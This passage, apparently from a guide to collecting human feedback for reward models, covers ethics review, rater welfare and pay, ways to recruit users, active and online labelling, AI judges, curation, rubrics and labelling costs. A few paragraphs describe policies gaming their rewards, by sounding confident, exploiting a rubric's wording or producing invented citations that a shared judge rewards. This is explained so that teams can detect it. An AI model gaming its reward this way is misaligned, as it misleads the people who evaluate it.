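If the team assigns patients to different versions of the assistant and measures effects on their health, the study is a clinical trial under the Common Rule. If the trial is federally supported, the team must publish the consent form. Food and Drug Administration rules may also apply if the assistant is a medical product that the agency regulates.

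When the users are patients, the protocol has to cover what happens during a conversation as well as how the team stores the ratings. Somebody must be responsible for responding if a patient reports an emergency. Patients must also know that refusing to rate answers won't affect their care. Those who refuse may be sicker or less trusting, so the team should record how many refuse and avoid presenting the ratings as the view of all patients.

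#### A company training on its users' thumbs

A company that pays for its own product development normally doesn't need approval from a review board under the Common Rule. Improving one product may not count as research, because the aim is not generalizable knowledge. Publishing general findings could make the work count as research, but the rule still wouldn't bind a privately funded company that had not agreed to follow it.

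Working with a university can change whether ethics review is required. If the university's researchers receive identifiable conversations, they need to go through their own institution's review. If the company removes all identifiers before sharing the conversations, and the researchers neither contact users nor try to identify them, the work may be exempt or outside the rule. In that case, no board has examined how the company collected the data, a gap similar to the one Kaushik and colleagues describe.

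The company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to train on ratings and conversations from users in the EU. A thumbs-up reveals little by itself, but training a reward model also requires the prompt and the answer, which may contain health information.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends following IRB practices even where no board has authority. For this design, that would mean telling users how the company will use their reactions, letting them refuse without losing the service, and having someone outside the product team review experiments that could harm users.

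### Risks to the raters

Reading large amounts of distressing text can harm people. Shmueli and colleagues cite the Linguistic Data Consortium, a producer of language datasets, where some annotators of broadcast news reported intense irritation and nightmares about their work. The consortium arranged activities to relieve the stress. Raters who help make a chatbot safer may have to read about abuse or suicide for hours.

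Whether raters count as human subjects is a poor guide to their risk of harm. A psychology study that has people rate recipes may go through ethics review, while a project that has contractors provoke a chatbot into abusive replies may not. Kaushik and colleagues accept that workers who aren't classed as human subjects can be at risk, but argue for protecting them through employment law and workplace safety rules rather than by widening the definition.

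Low pay is also a problem. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite estimates of about $3 an hour for work on Mechanical Turk, well below the US federal minimum wage. The ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sets the minimum wage in the data collector's country as the lowest acceptable pay. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* suggests also considering the workers' local wage and paying more for risky work.

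Before people accept a distressing task, they should see a description of the worst material and perhaps a mild example. They should be able to skip items, take breaks and stop early, and still be paid for the time they worked. Confidentiality agreements must not discourage them from reporting harm. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, warns that the language of commercial contracts can discourage such reports even when the contract allows them.

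Letting raters skip items protects them but changes the data. If a team sends out 1,000 comparisons about self-harm and 1,000 about cooking, and raters skip 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the reward model gets 700 labels on the topic where mistakes are more dangerous and 980 on the other. Those 700 labels also come disproportionately from people who find the material easier to read. The team can send skipped items to raters who have chosen to work on that topic, but it should not pressure the original raters to finish them.

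### Protection and delay

The case for ethics review rests on the harm researchers did without it. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, researchers withheld treatment from 399 Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. US rules on consent and ethics boards followed. Shmueli and colleagues cite a finding that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974, but acknowledge that the boards' effectiveness is hard to measure. An outside reviewer can also see problems that a team with a deadline may overlook, such as an ID that exposes a worker's identity.

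Critics say ethics review is too bureaucratic for low-risk social science. Shmueli and colleagues, who favour more attention to workers' risks, also warn that treating every crowdworker as a human subject could have a "chilling effect". University researchers, who are the most able to publish independent evidence about reward models, would have the least data because they would wait for approval while companies collected the same data immediately.

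Investigators at Boston University are mostly satisfied with ethics review. In a survey covering 92 protocols from the first half of 2026, 98% agreed that the board had focused appropriately on protecting participants, and 91% found the review time acceptable. But the survey reached only people whose studies had received a decision, so it leaves out anyone who gave up or never applied.

Delay is a weak argument against ethics review for a simple rating task at an institution that grants approval in a week or two. The argument is much stronger for repeated collection at a hospital whose board takes 40 days to approve each change. A well-written protocol can remove most of the delay at such a hospital without removing the review.

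### How often papers mention review

Researchers have counted how often papers mention ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues covered natural language processing papers. Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared papers in psychology and at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, with machine learning papers that used crowdworkers. McKee looked at papers published at NeurIPS and AAAI, a general AI conference, that had collected any original human data.

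| Papers | Share that mention ethics review | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing, crowdsourcing, 2015–2020 | 2% (14 of 703) | Shmueli and colleagues |
| ICLR (machine learning), crowdsourcing, 2018–2022 | 5% (6 of 128) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| NeurIPS, crowdsourcing, 2018–2021 | 10% (15 of 143) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| AAAI, human data, 2021–2023 | 9.9% | McKee |
| NeurIPS, human data, 2021–2022 | 53.6% | McKee |
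| CHI, Mechanical Turk, 2022 | 42% (28 of 66) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| Psychology, Mechanical Turk, 2021 | 72% (193 of 268) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |

McKee found that about 9% of papers at the two conferences collected human data. According to the abstract, under a quarter of these confirmed ethical review, but the figure in the detailed results is 25.8%. This is an average, and the share differed widely between the conferences. A language model counted the papers, so some may be in the wrong group.

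The figures for different conferences are not directly comparable. For example, *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) reports that 1.7% of papers at a major language conference in 2020 sought IRB approval, but that percentage is of all papers, including those that involved no participants.

The gap with psychology is partly due to the type of study. Almost all the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while in most of the machine learning papers, people evaluated a system's output. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt looked only at studies of behaviour, the share that mentioned ethics review was 45% at NeurIPS, 47% at CHI and 73% in psychology. None of the nine such papers at ICLR mentioned it. The remaining differences suggest that habits in each field matter too.

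Asking authors directly about pay and ethics review has had mixed results. NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about both in 2021. The share of crowdsourcing papers that reported pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, but the share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzes a 2025 language conference whose checklist now has separate questions on consent, ethics approval, recruitment and pay, and demographics.

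If a paper doesn't mention ethics review, that doesn't prove the team skipped it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) makes the same point about pay, training and demographics, which the papers it covers, from 2018 to 2025, often leave out.

Nor does an answer on a checklist show that a board saw the project. Three papers from 2026 explain why they had no review:

- *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites its institution's guidelines, under which hired annotators of this kind fall below the threshold.
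- *MemArena* (2026) points to its synthetic data, minimal risk and three unpaid annotators, who knew what the task involved.
- *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) calls its annotation "innocuous".

The first explanation is the strongest because it relies on the institution's own rule. Low risk can make research exempt, but it does not determine whether someone is a human subject.

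### Ways to reach real users

A company with a popular product can continuously collect user feedback, but most universities and small teams have no users of their own. They can reach users in several ways, each of which leaves out different people.

| Route | Who is missing | Answers people see | Consent and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation logs | People who never used the original service or did not agree to share | Older models' | Already set by the original collector |
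| Free public demo | People who have no reason to try an unknown chatbot | The current policy's | The team writes its own terms |
| Partner organization | People whom the partner doesn't serve | The current policy's | A contract with the partner as well as users' consent |
| Paid participants acting as users | People with an urgent need, and those who don't use recruitment sites | The current policy's | A consent form before the task |

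#### Public conversation logs

Logs are the quickest way to collect real users' requests, including ones that no researcher would have thought to invent. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The offer attracted people who wanted free access and probably discouraged those with private problems, so the logs may contain few relevant examples for training a reward model for medical or legal advice.

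The Common Rule exempts research that reuses publicly available information about people, even if it identifies them. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. A dataset's licence can also restrict how a team uses it. The first Chatbot Arena release licensed users' prompts for commercial use, but licensed the models' answers only for non-commercial use. Model providers' terms may also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

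A team can avoid some of these limits by keeping only the prompts, generating new answers with its own policy and paying people to compare them. The comparisons are then on-policy, but the judges are no longer the people who asked the questions.

#### A free public demo

A demo gives the team new conversations and direct contact with users. It has to attract people who could use a better-known chatbot instead, so the first visitors are likely to be AI enthusiasts. It also needs computing power, moderation and, if the approved protocol covers only adults, a way to keep out children.

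Small demos should ask users for judgements instead of waiting for reactions. At the rate in Han and colleagues' study of heart reactions, a demo with 1,000 messages a day would get one heart a day and need about five and a half years to collect 2,000. If the team showed two answers for one in every 20 messages, and half of those users chose between them, it would have 2,000 comparisons in 80 days. Those users would still be volunteers, so their choices would carry the biases of a self-selected group.

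#### A partner organization

A hospital, charity or public library can introduce a team to people with real needs. Its users may include older people and others who would never visit an AI demo. But a cancer charity's users can't represent everyone who asks medical questions, and people may rate a tool more generously if it comes from an organization they trust.

The two organizations have to agree on who stores the conversations, who answers complaints and whether the team may keep the trained reward model when the partnership ends. For most federally supported research across several US institutions, a single ethics board reviews the American part of the project, but even that takes time to arrange. At the Icahn School, the median time to confirm reliance on an outside board was 38 days in late 2024. At UT Southwestern, the monthly medians ranged from 9 to 45 days.

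A partner without its own board can use an independent one. *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* notes that some committees outside any institution review research for a fee.

#### Paid participants acting as users

Paying people to use the assistant is the easiest way to control how feedback is collected. The team can recruit by age, language or profession, obtain consent before the conversation, and ask everyone for a judgement so that feedback doesn't come only from users with strong feelings.

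Participants given an invented problem can't find out whether the advice works. Someone pretending to have a rash, for example, can only say whether the advice is clear. Asking participants to bring a real question makes the conversation more natural, but it may also bring in private health information and lead to a stricter ethics review. Researchers can compromise by asking for real questions on ordinary matters, such as travel or household repairs, and using written scenarios for medical ones.

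A team can check how much acting affects the results by having both real users and paid participants judge the same answers. For example, it could take 300 pairs of answers to questions from a partner's users, ask both those users and paid participants which answer in each pair they prefer, and compare their choices. If the two groups agree about as often as two users judging the same pair do, paid participants are a reasonable substitute for that topic. If they agree much less often, more paid ratings will only make the reward model more confident about the wrong preferences.

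## Getting more from a limited number of human labels

A team that cannot afford more human judgements can choose more carefully which questions to ask people, or use the judgements it already has to guide cheaper labelling by AI models. In experiments, both approaches have cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of ten or more, though most of these experiments used a model to simulate the human labellers.

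### Collecting labels while the policy trains

In offline training, a team collects all its comparisons on the starting model's answers before training the policy. In online training, people compare answers from the current policy, and the team updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch. This keeps the comparisons on-policy, but people have to be available throughout the run.

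*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared offline and fully online training. The experiments used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 prompts, each with one comparison. They also tested a compromise that collected fresh answers after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained both models from scratch each time. For the same number of comparisons, the compromise and fully online training both did much better than offline training.

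Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The DeepMind team prevented this by adding a small constant to the training signal. The signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. If the prediction is 60%, one answer gets +0.10 and the other −0.10. Adding a constant of, say, 0.02 changes these to +0.12 and −0.08. With this change, the policy kept improving at the full learning rate. The team did not aim to publish enough detail to reproduce the runs, so anyone copying the method will have to find a suitable constant by trial and error.

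Fresh labels also helped in a different kind of experiment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a story-writing model several times from the same starting point, using judges saved at different stages of an earlier run. The judge that had learned only from the starting model's stories could not bring the model to full performance, but judges that had also learned from later stories could.

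### Choosing which answers to compare

With online training, researchers still have to choose which two answers to show people. In the plain online version, Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt and picked two at random. In their best version, they chose the pair as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks, all attached to the same reward model, each predict which answer in each pair would win. Every network has a fixed part with random weights and a part that learns. Their predictions therefore start out different and come together only where the data settle the question.
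3. The system calculates how much the 100 predictions vary for each pair, and sends the pair with the largest variance for judgement.
4. After 64 prompts, the new choices update the reward model, the 100 networks and the policy. The updated policy then answers the next 64 prompts.

The 100 networks are used only to choose the questions, and together they add less than 5% to the reward model's size. A separate part of the model produces the scores used to train the policy.

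The variance matters because a close call and an open question can have the same average prediction.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 networks predict 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | Half predict 90%, half predict 10% | 50% | 0.16 |
| C | All 100 networks predict 95% | 95% | 0 |

Pair A is probably a toss-up, so one more judgement would add little. In pair B, half of the networks must be badly wrong, and a single human choice would help show which half, because it is nine times as likely under one half's predictions as under the other's. A method that selects pairs whose average prediction is near 50% would treat A and B the same.

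One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show which reading people prefer.

This method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Reported reductions in the number of comparisons needed were two- to fivefold for earlier selection methods, which were tested on a narrower range of prompts. The tenfold reduction comes from online training, the nudge and the choice of pairs together, so a team that adopts only the choice of pairs should expect a smaller one.

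#### The simulated judge

Asghari and colleagues simulated all of these choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the model to score both answers, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The simulated judge therefore sometimes picked the lower-scored answer, but the underlying scores stayed fixed. Real judges also disagree with one another, get tired, and sometimes hold circular preferences.

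The same simulator also measured the win rate. If it rates confident answers higher than people do, a policy that quickly learns to sound confident will look more efficient. Selecting informative comparisons might even help the policy learn such quirks sooner. A team that tries this method with paid raters should have people who did not supply the training labels compare the final policy with the starting model.

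The networks also share a weakness because they all use the same internal representation of an answer, which their training does not change. If that representation does not distinguish a real source from an invented one, the 100 networks' predictions will agree in both cases, and nothing will prompt the system to request a human label.

People would still have to make up to 20,000 comparisons, in 313 batches of 64, and training would have to wait for each batch. If each batch takes an hour to come back, the total wait is 13 days. Larger batches would reduce the delay but leave the policy with older information.

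#### The thousandfold projection

DeepMind's paper also projects that a million comparisons collected this way would match a billion collected offline. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve:

Win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection goes five times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, faster than the square-root-of-log law suggests. If either curve levels off earlier, the thousandfold figure is wrong, but the tenfold saving does not depend on the formula.

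### Why seeking uncertainty can waste comparisons

Many other online methods add a bonus to the policy's training objective for answers whose reward is still uncertain. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that such a method can keep collecting labels that do not reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose there are three possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B and C each with a reward of 0. The method measures every reward relative to A, but the first comparison happens to be between B and C, or between two copies of one of them. How B and C compare with A is still highly uncertain, so both get a large bonus and the policy generates them more often. The next comparison is then also likely to be between B and C, which gives no information about how either differs from A, only more about how they differ from each other.

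Li and Yan show that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point or more below the best achievable result for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the model allows and β is the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is more than 240 million rounds.

Always comparing new answers with the starting model's answers doesn't solve the problem. If the starting model mostly writes poor answers, the new answer wins nearly every time, so the labels barely distinguish one new answer from another. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which improves as the current policy does. Their guarantee covers a fixed list of possible answers, a much simpler problem than free text, but the advice applies to free text too. Raters should compare an answer of uncertain quality with a good answer that the policy might otherwise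 give.

Limited data can also stop a policy from asking a question again. If two or three careless judgements make a certain kind of answer look bad, the policy soon stops writing it, and nobody gets the chance to correct the mistake. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, respond with a bonus for comparisons that past data cover poorly. They describe the difference between two answers by a list of numbers, ψ, taken from the language model's last layer. The bonus is proportional to:

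√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The matrix V adds up the differences that people have already judged, plus a small constant. Suppose answers differ in only two ways, tone and sourcing, and people have judged 99 pairs that differ in tone and none that differ in sourcing. With a constant of 1, V has the entries 100 and 1. The bonus for a new pair is then proportional to √(1/100), or 0.1, if the pair differs in tone, and to 1 if it differs in sourcing.

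This method doesn't need a set of 100 networks, and Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier exploration methods. But V records only which differences people judged, not what they decided, so 99 contradictory judgements about tone shrink the bonus as much as 99 unanimous ones.

### Labels from AI models

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model that reads two answers and picks one. People still have to write the judge's instructions and check its choices. The labels are cheap, so the main question is how their errors differ from those in human labels.

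In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 comparisons that users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had already judged. The model agreed with the users 68% of the time, but users make mistakes too, so it may be right more often than that. For example, if a user's vote matches the true preference 75% of the time and errors are independent, a model that is right 86% of the time would agree with 68% of the votes.

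A reward model trained on 110,000 of Gemini's labels had a worse loss on held-out human comparisons than one trained on 45,000 human labels, even though Gemini's labels should be the better training data on that assumption. Combining the two sets without reweighting was no better than using the human labels alone. If Gemini's errors were random, the larger number of labels should have more than made up for them, so its choices probably differ from people's in a consistent direction.

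Part of the problem may be that the model judge is too consistent. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model trained on their choices learns to predict about 70%, which gives an average loss of 0.61. A model judge that follows the majority picks A every time, so a reward model trained on its labels learns to predict closer to 95%. Its loss on real people's choices is then 0.93, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%, even though it favors the majority's answer. Because the experiment measured loss, it can't separate the damage caused by overconfidence from the damage caused by wrong choices.

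Errors that the judge shares with the policy are harder to detect. If both learned from similar text, both may treat an invented but plausible citation as a sign of quality. The judge rewards it, the policy produces more of it, and a test that uses the same judge shows an improvement. Having several models vote removes errors unique to one model but not errors they share. People therefore need to audit the judge's decisions, including the answers it scores highest.

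### Using human labels to guide AI judges

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, used human labels to direct AI judges. They started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of these pairs, language models had written the prompts, the answers or both. They curated the pairs in two stages.

#### Stage one, with people

Before anyone labels a pair, language models write a description of it that covers the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. In a check of 500 descriptions, people accepted 96% of the task types and 87% of the judgements about objectivity. The labelling then proceeds in a loop.

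1. People verify a set of pairs. They may use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, but they make the final decision themselves. The results form the gold set.
2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tests it on the gold set.
3. The reward model's errors decide what to label next. For each gold pair it gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar pairs in the unverified pool. For a pair it gets right with probability p, the system finds 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A hesitant correct prediction of 0.6 brings in four similar pairs and a confident one of 0.9 brings in one.
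4. Several language models label the new pairs. Each judge first sees up to eight similar pairs with their human labels, and the system combines the judges' votes.

The team went round this loop eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. People fully verified fewer than 500,000.

#### Stage two, without people

Tens of millions of pairs remained, each with a label from its original source. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs to approximate their annotators' preferences. A pair could keep its label if this model and either the AI judges or the best reward model from stage one agreed with the label. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling. When the best stage-one model disagreed with a label, the AI judges re-evaluated the pair, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions.

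The final training set had 26 million pairs. In an extra experiment, the team swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs. Adding these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were apparently backwards, although the team did not check the swapped pairs rigorously.

### Which parts of the curation helped

More data did not help without curation. On an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over one trained on the small starting set. With curation, scores kept rising as data was added, and a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Pooling the existing public datasets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

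Liu and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately, in one round of stage one. Filtering the new pairs with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points. The reward model scored 0.9 points higher when the AI judges were given similar human-labelled pairs than when the same judges worked without them.

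The information and tools annotators had mattered just as much. The starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 74.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Each version used a different sample of pairs, and reward models trained on the three samples beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the last is too large for that. A team with a fixed number of labels should probably spend some of its money on better tools for its annotators.

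The team also relabelled its gold set in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

In the table, guided AI judges seem to match the original labels better than people do. Those labels came from people who had used AI assistants and followed the same guidelines, so any method that also uses AI and those guidelines has an advantage. The comparison measures how well each method reproduces the team's standard, but it doesn't measure how good that standard is.

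There is also some evidence from policy training, which matters because benchmark scores predict its results poorly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 40.9 on four tests of general ability after training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 34.4 after training with an older 27-billion-parameter one.

The method still depends on hundreds of thousands of careful human decisions, and mistakes can go unnoticed in both of its stages. In stage one, annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they could not tell which answer was better. The gold set is therefore least useful for questions of taste and values, where human judgement is hardest to replace. The fixed guidelines also make labels more consistent but represent minority preferences less well, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

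The stage-two checks only catch labels that disagree with the reward models' predictions. If both models tend to score longer answers higher, the checks will miss wrong labels that favour the longer answer and flag correct ones that favour the shorter answer. Over millions of pairs, this filtering could strengthen a bias that was small in the human data. A simple test is to compare how often the longer answer wins before and after filtering.

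### Written feedback for a cheaper judge

A comparison records which answer an expert preferred but not why. Ye and Benton tested whether a cheap judge can learn more from an expert's written critiques. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write 1,000-word plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for the expert. In the other, the smaller Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

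The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each sampled answer and then scored it from 0 to 100. The judge, which started as a copy of the policy, learned from this feedback and scored the policy's answers during training. The system periodically collected new critiques of the policy's latest answers and updated the judge.

Ye and Benton report results as a percentage of a performance gap, where 0% is the starting model's performance and 100% is the performance the policy reaches when the expert scores every training answer. The gap was 18 points for the research plans and 39 points for the stories.

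| How the cheap judge learned | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) | Stories (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions only | 39% | 8% |
| From rubrics based on the critiques | About 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on the critiques | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80% with 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer |

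For the research plans, the lighter version of fine-tuning began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. For the stories, the rubrics used about 3,000 expert samples in total. The ratios in the table then imply about 150,000 samples for direct training with the expert, 7,500 for the version that recovered 80% of the gap, and 50,000 for the version that recovered all of it.

The expert's written critiques helped more than the scores. When the cheap judge learned only from the scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, overoptimization began within 200 training steps after every update. When it learned only from the critiques, it did as well as with both. Human experts may also find it easier to say what is wrong with an answer than to decide between a 68 and a 71.

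Fine-tuning needs a fairly large first batch of critiques. Fine-tuning the story judge on too few made it agree less with the expert, and agreement recovered only with more data and repeated passes. A team with 200 critiques would be safer putting them into the judge's instructions.

Ye and Benton, in contrast to DeepMind, found that selecting samples carefully did not help. They tried sending the expert the stories on which the cheap judge's repeated scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better judge than random selection. The two results may be compatible, because Ye and Benton used only five to ten critiques to write a set of instructions, while the DeepMind method chose thousands of comparisons.

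#### What a human expert would change

Even with these savings, 7,500 critiques at 20 minutes each would take an expert 2,500 hours. Some of that effort goes into checking the policy. In the rubric experiments, the system collected about 100 expert scores at each check to see whether true quality had started to fall, and measuring agreement between the judge and the expert took at least 800 more.

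A human panel would also be less consistent than Opus 4.1, whose scores typically varied by four or five points out of 100 when it graded the same story repeatedly. The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had different standards, so a judge trained on critiques from all of them would have had contradictory examples. The team would have to agree on a standard first or train a separate judge for each expert.

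Shared errors are a particular concern in the research-plan experiment because the policy, the cheap judge and the expert were all Claude models. A weakness they all shared would not appear in any of the scores. Ye and Benton also studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and they describe the simulated expert as a simplification.

### Rubrics as rewards

An expert can also write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. A language model then checks each new answer against the rubric, and the total score becomes the reward.

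An expert's rubric for a question can score every answer the policy writes to it, whereas a comparison covers only two answers. If the question is whether to use antibiotics for a cold, a doctor might give five points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, three for listing symptoms that need a doctor's attention, and two for suggesting ways to feel better. An answer that meets the first and third items gets 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

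Ye and Benton's rubric experiments give some idea of how well this works. A strong model wrote the rubrics in place of an expert. It received ten answers, each graded by both the expert and the cheap judge, and wrote instructions to correct the differences. For the stories, the system produced 20 rubrics, tested how well each matched the expert's scores, and averaged the rewards from the best three. Choosing between rubrics and checking for overoptimization used most of the expert samples.

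Training on these rubrics closed up to 35% of the gap for stories, and almost all of the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, the rewards were close to their maximum even though the expert's scores had stopped rising, so the rubric could no longer distinguish good stories from better ones. For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original grading instructions. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt helped very little with the stories and not at all with the plans.

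A creative story is probably close to the worst case for a rubric, since much of its quality is hard to itemize. Rubrics are better suited to questions with definite requirements. On RewardBench 2, the rubric-based judge LMUnit averages 82.1%, below the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork model (84.1%) and the version also trained on swapped pairs (86.5%). But on questions with several right answers, LMUnit scores 90.1%, while the two Skywork models score 81.2% and 83.9%.

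Rubrics usually fail because they leave something out. An answer about colds could meet all three of the doctor's items, recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and still get 10 out of 10. The policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of an item, such as by attaching the same list of warning symptoms to every answer. The expert therefore has to read the highest-scoring answers during training, add items for new faults, and deduct points for harmful content. If the cheap model can't determine whether an answer meets an item, adding detail to the rubric won't help.

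### Weighting noisy data towards a trusted set

Many teams have a large, messy collection of comparisons and a small set they trust. Driss and colleagues use the trusted set to decide how much each other comparison should count. Every comparison starts with a weight of 1, which multiplies its loss in training. The method then works in a loop.

1. Train the reward model for part of a run with the current weights.
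2. Measure its loss on the trusted set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each comparison had counted slightly more. Retraining once per comparison would be impossible, so the method differentiates through the training steps and gets all the effects together.
4. Raise the weights of comparisons that help on the trusted set and lower the weights of those that hurt, but never below zero. Then continue training.

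The trusted set for science, mathematics and programming had 6,796 comparisons, labelled by qualified people or checked against known solutions. The large collection was 155,577 votes by Arena users. With equal weights, the reward model's loss on separate test comparisons from the trusted source was 0.663, little better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which raised the typical probability the model gave the correct choice from about 52% to 57%.

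Driss and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These made an unweighted reward model worse, especially when they were a large part of the data. Weighting restored the lost performance in almost every case. The weights of the flagged comparisons drifted down during training, even though the method had no information about which comparisons were flagged.

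With weights, training on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 Gemini labels together now gave a better reward model than training on the human labels alone. The weights give more influence to the Gemini labels that agree with the trusted set's standard.

Dropping the least useful comparisons is simpler but riskier. When one standard selection method kept only the top 10% of the Arena votes, the shorter answer had won in 81% of the selected pairs, compared with 40% in the full collection. A reward model trained on those pairs had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing.

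A team can calculate weights with a small reward model and reuse them for larger ones. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. In another version, a simple formula with 4,609 parameters predicts a comparison's weight from its text. The formula was fitted to a collection based on 45,000 votes and also worked on the full set of 155,577, most of which was not used to fit it.

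#### How much trusted data to hold back

Trusted comparisons can also be used directly as training data, and splitting them between training and setting the weights worked best. The team held back 250 of the science comparisons to set the weights and trained on the rest. This gave a lower test loss than using all of them for either purpose, both with the full set of 6,796 comparisons and with a quarter of it. Driss and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical model, that a trusted set too small to learn from directly can still be large enough to identify good training data.

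A small trusted set is easy to overfit. In one experiment, the weights were adjusted to lower the reward model's loss on 3,000 expert-level Arena comparisons. The first few adjustments improved the model on new comparisons of the same kind, but later ones made it worse, even as the loss on the trusted set kept falling. To tell when to stop, the team needs another set of human labels that isn't used to set the weights. The main experiments used 100 comparisons for this, which is very few.

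The larger risk is that the trusted set has gaps or biases. If none of its comparisons involves medical advice, the method does nothing to preserve the votes that teach the reward model about medical advice, and may push their weights towards zero. If its judges favour long answers, the method will raise the weights of votes that reward length. The expert-level set came from Arena's own users, so it could not reveal a bias that most of those users share. A mistake in one trusted label can change the weights of thousands of votes, so the people who choose and label the trusted set have a large influence on the reward model.

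## A worked budget and calendar

A human label can cost ten cents or more than ten dollars, depending on who gives it and how long it takes. Other projects' totals are therefore a poor guide, and a team has to calculate its own from the number of labels, the minutes each one takes and the hourly pay.

### What labels have cost

Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team give one of the more detailed public accounts of labelling time and costs. They had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At that pace, the annotators would have produced about 78,000 to 117,000 labels in total, for about $8,000 to $82,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, which kept the cost down.

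They also offer a sample plan for $50,000, using assumed prices. It has 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05, and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01. The first two items use up the $50,000. Three million filtered pairs would add another $30,000, so a team that copies the plan would spend about $80,000.

Expert labels are usually slower and more expensive. For *ProMedical* (2026), ten licensed physicians compared medical answers and checked them against detailed rubrics. Each comparison took about 30 minutes and paid $4, or about $8 an hour. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours judging AI-written legal work, producing about 3,000 comparisons and rubric scores. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, though some lawyers worked for free. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical AI, physicians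 prepared and reviewed 80 cases for about 860,000 yen. Commercial AI services for the same project cost $60.

| Project | Work | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
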